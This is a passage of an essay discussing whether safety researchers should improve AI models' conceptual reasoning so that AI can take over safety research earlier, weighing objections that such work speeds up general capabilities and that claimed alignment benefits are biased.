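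Greenblatt and Stastny, of Redwood Research, want developers to make AI capable of taking over safety research earlier, relative to when it reaches more dangerous abilities. They think it is safer to hand the work to a less capable model, so they favour improving the skills that safety research needs most, such as reasoning about messy conceptual questions. Another researcher agreed that more people should work on this, but said it blends into ordinary capabilities research, so its benefits are less specific to safety and it is more awkward for a safety researcher to do.

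An opponent of the plan argues that poor judgement on questions without ground truth holds back AI research in general, so fixing it would speed up the whole field and leave less time for other safety work. Supporters sometimes reply that a small group cannot add much to what the companies are already doing. The opponent finds this hard to reconcile with the plan's optimism, because if outsiders can make easy progress on a skill that overlaps with general ability, the companies have not yet found all the easy gains.

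The same opponent cites "let's think step by step" as a warning, arguing that this harmless-looking prompt led to reasoning models. It is a weak example of safety research causing harm, since GPT-3 users found the technique on their own in 2020. But it does show how quickly a method for drawing out one ability can spread to others, which makes it hard to improve models at philosophy alone.

Many researchers defend such work by saying that it advances capabilities but advances alignment more. A commenter on *a note about differential technological development*, which discusses this defence, points out that most of the supposed alignment benefits have not happened yet. People can therefore argue for either conclusion, and tend to reach the one that favours their own work. The estimates for RLHF may be biased in the same way, since the man who had done the work gave the low figure and one of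 his critics gave the high one.
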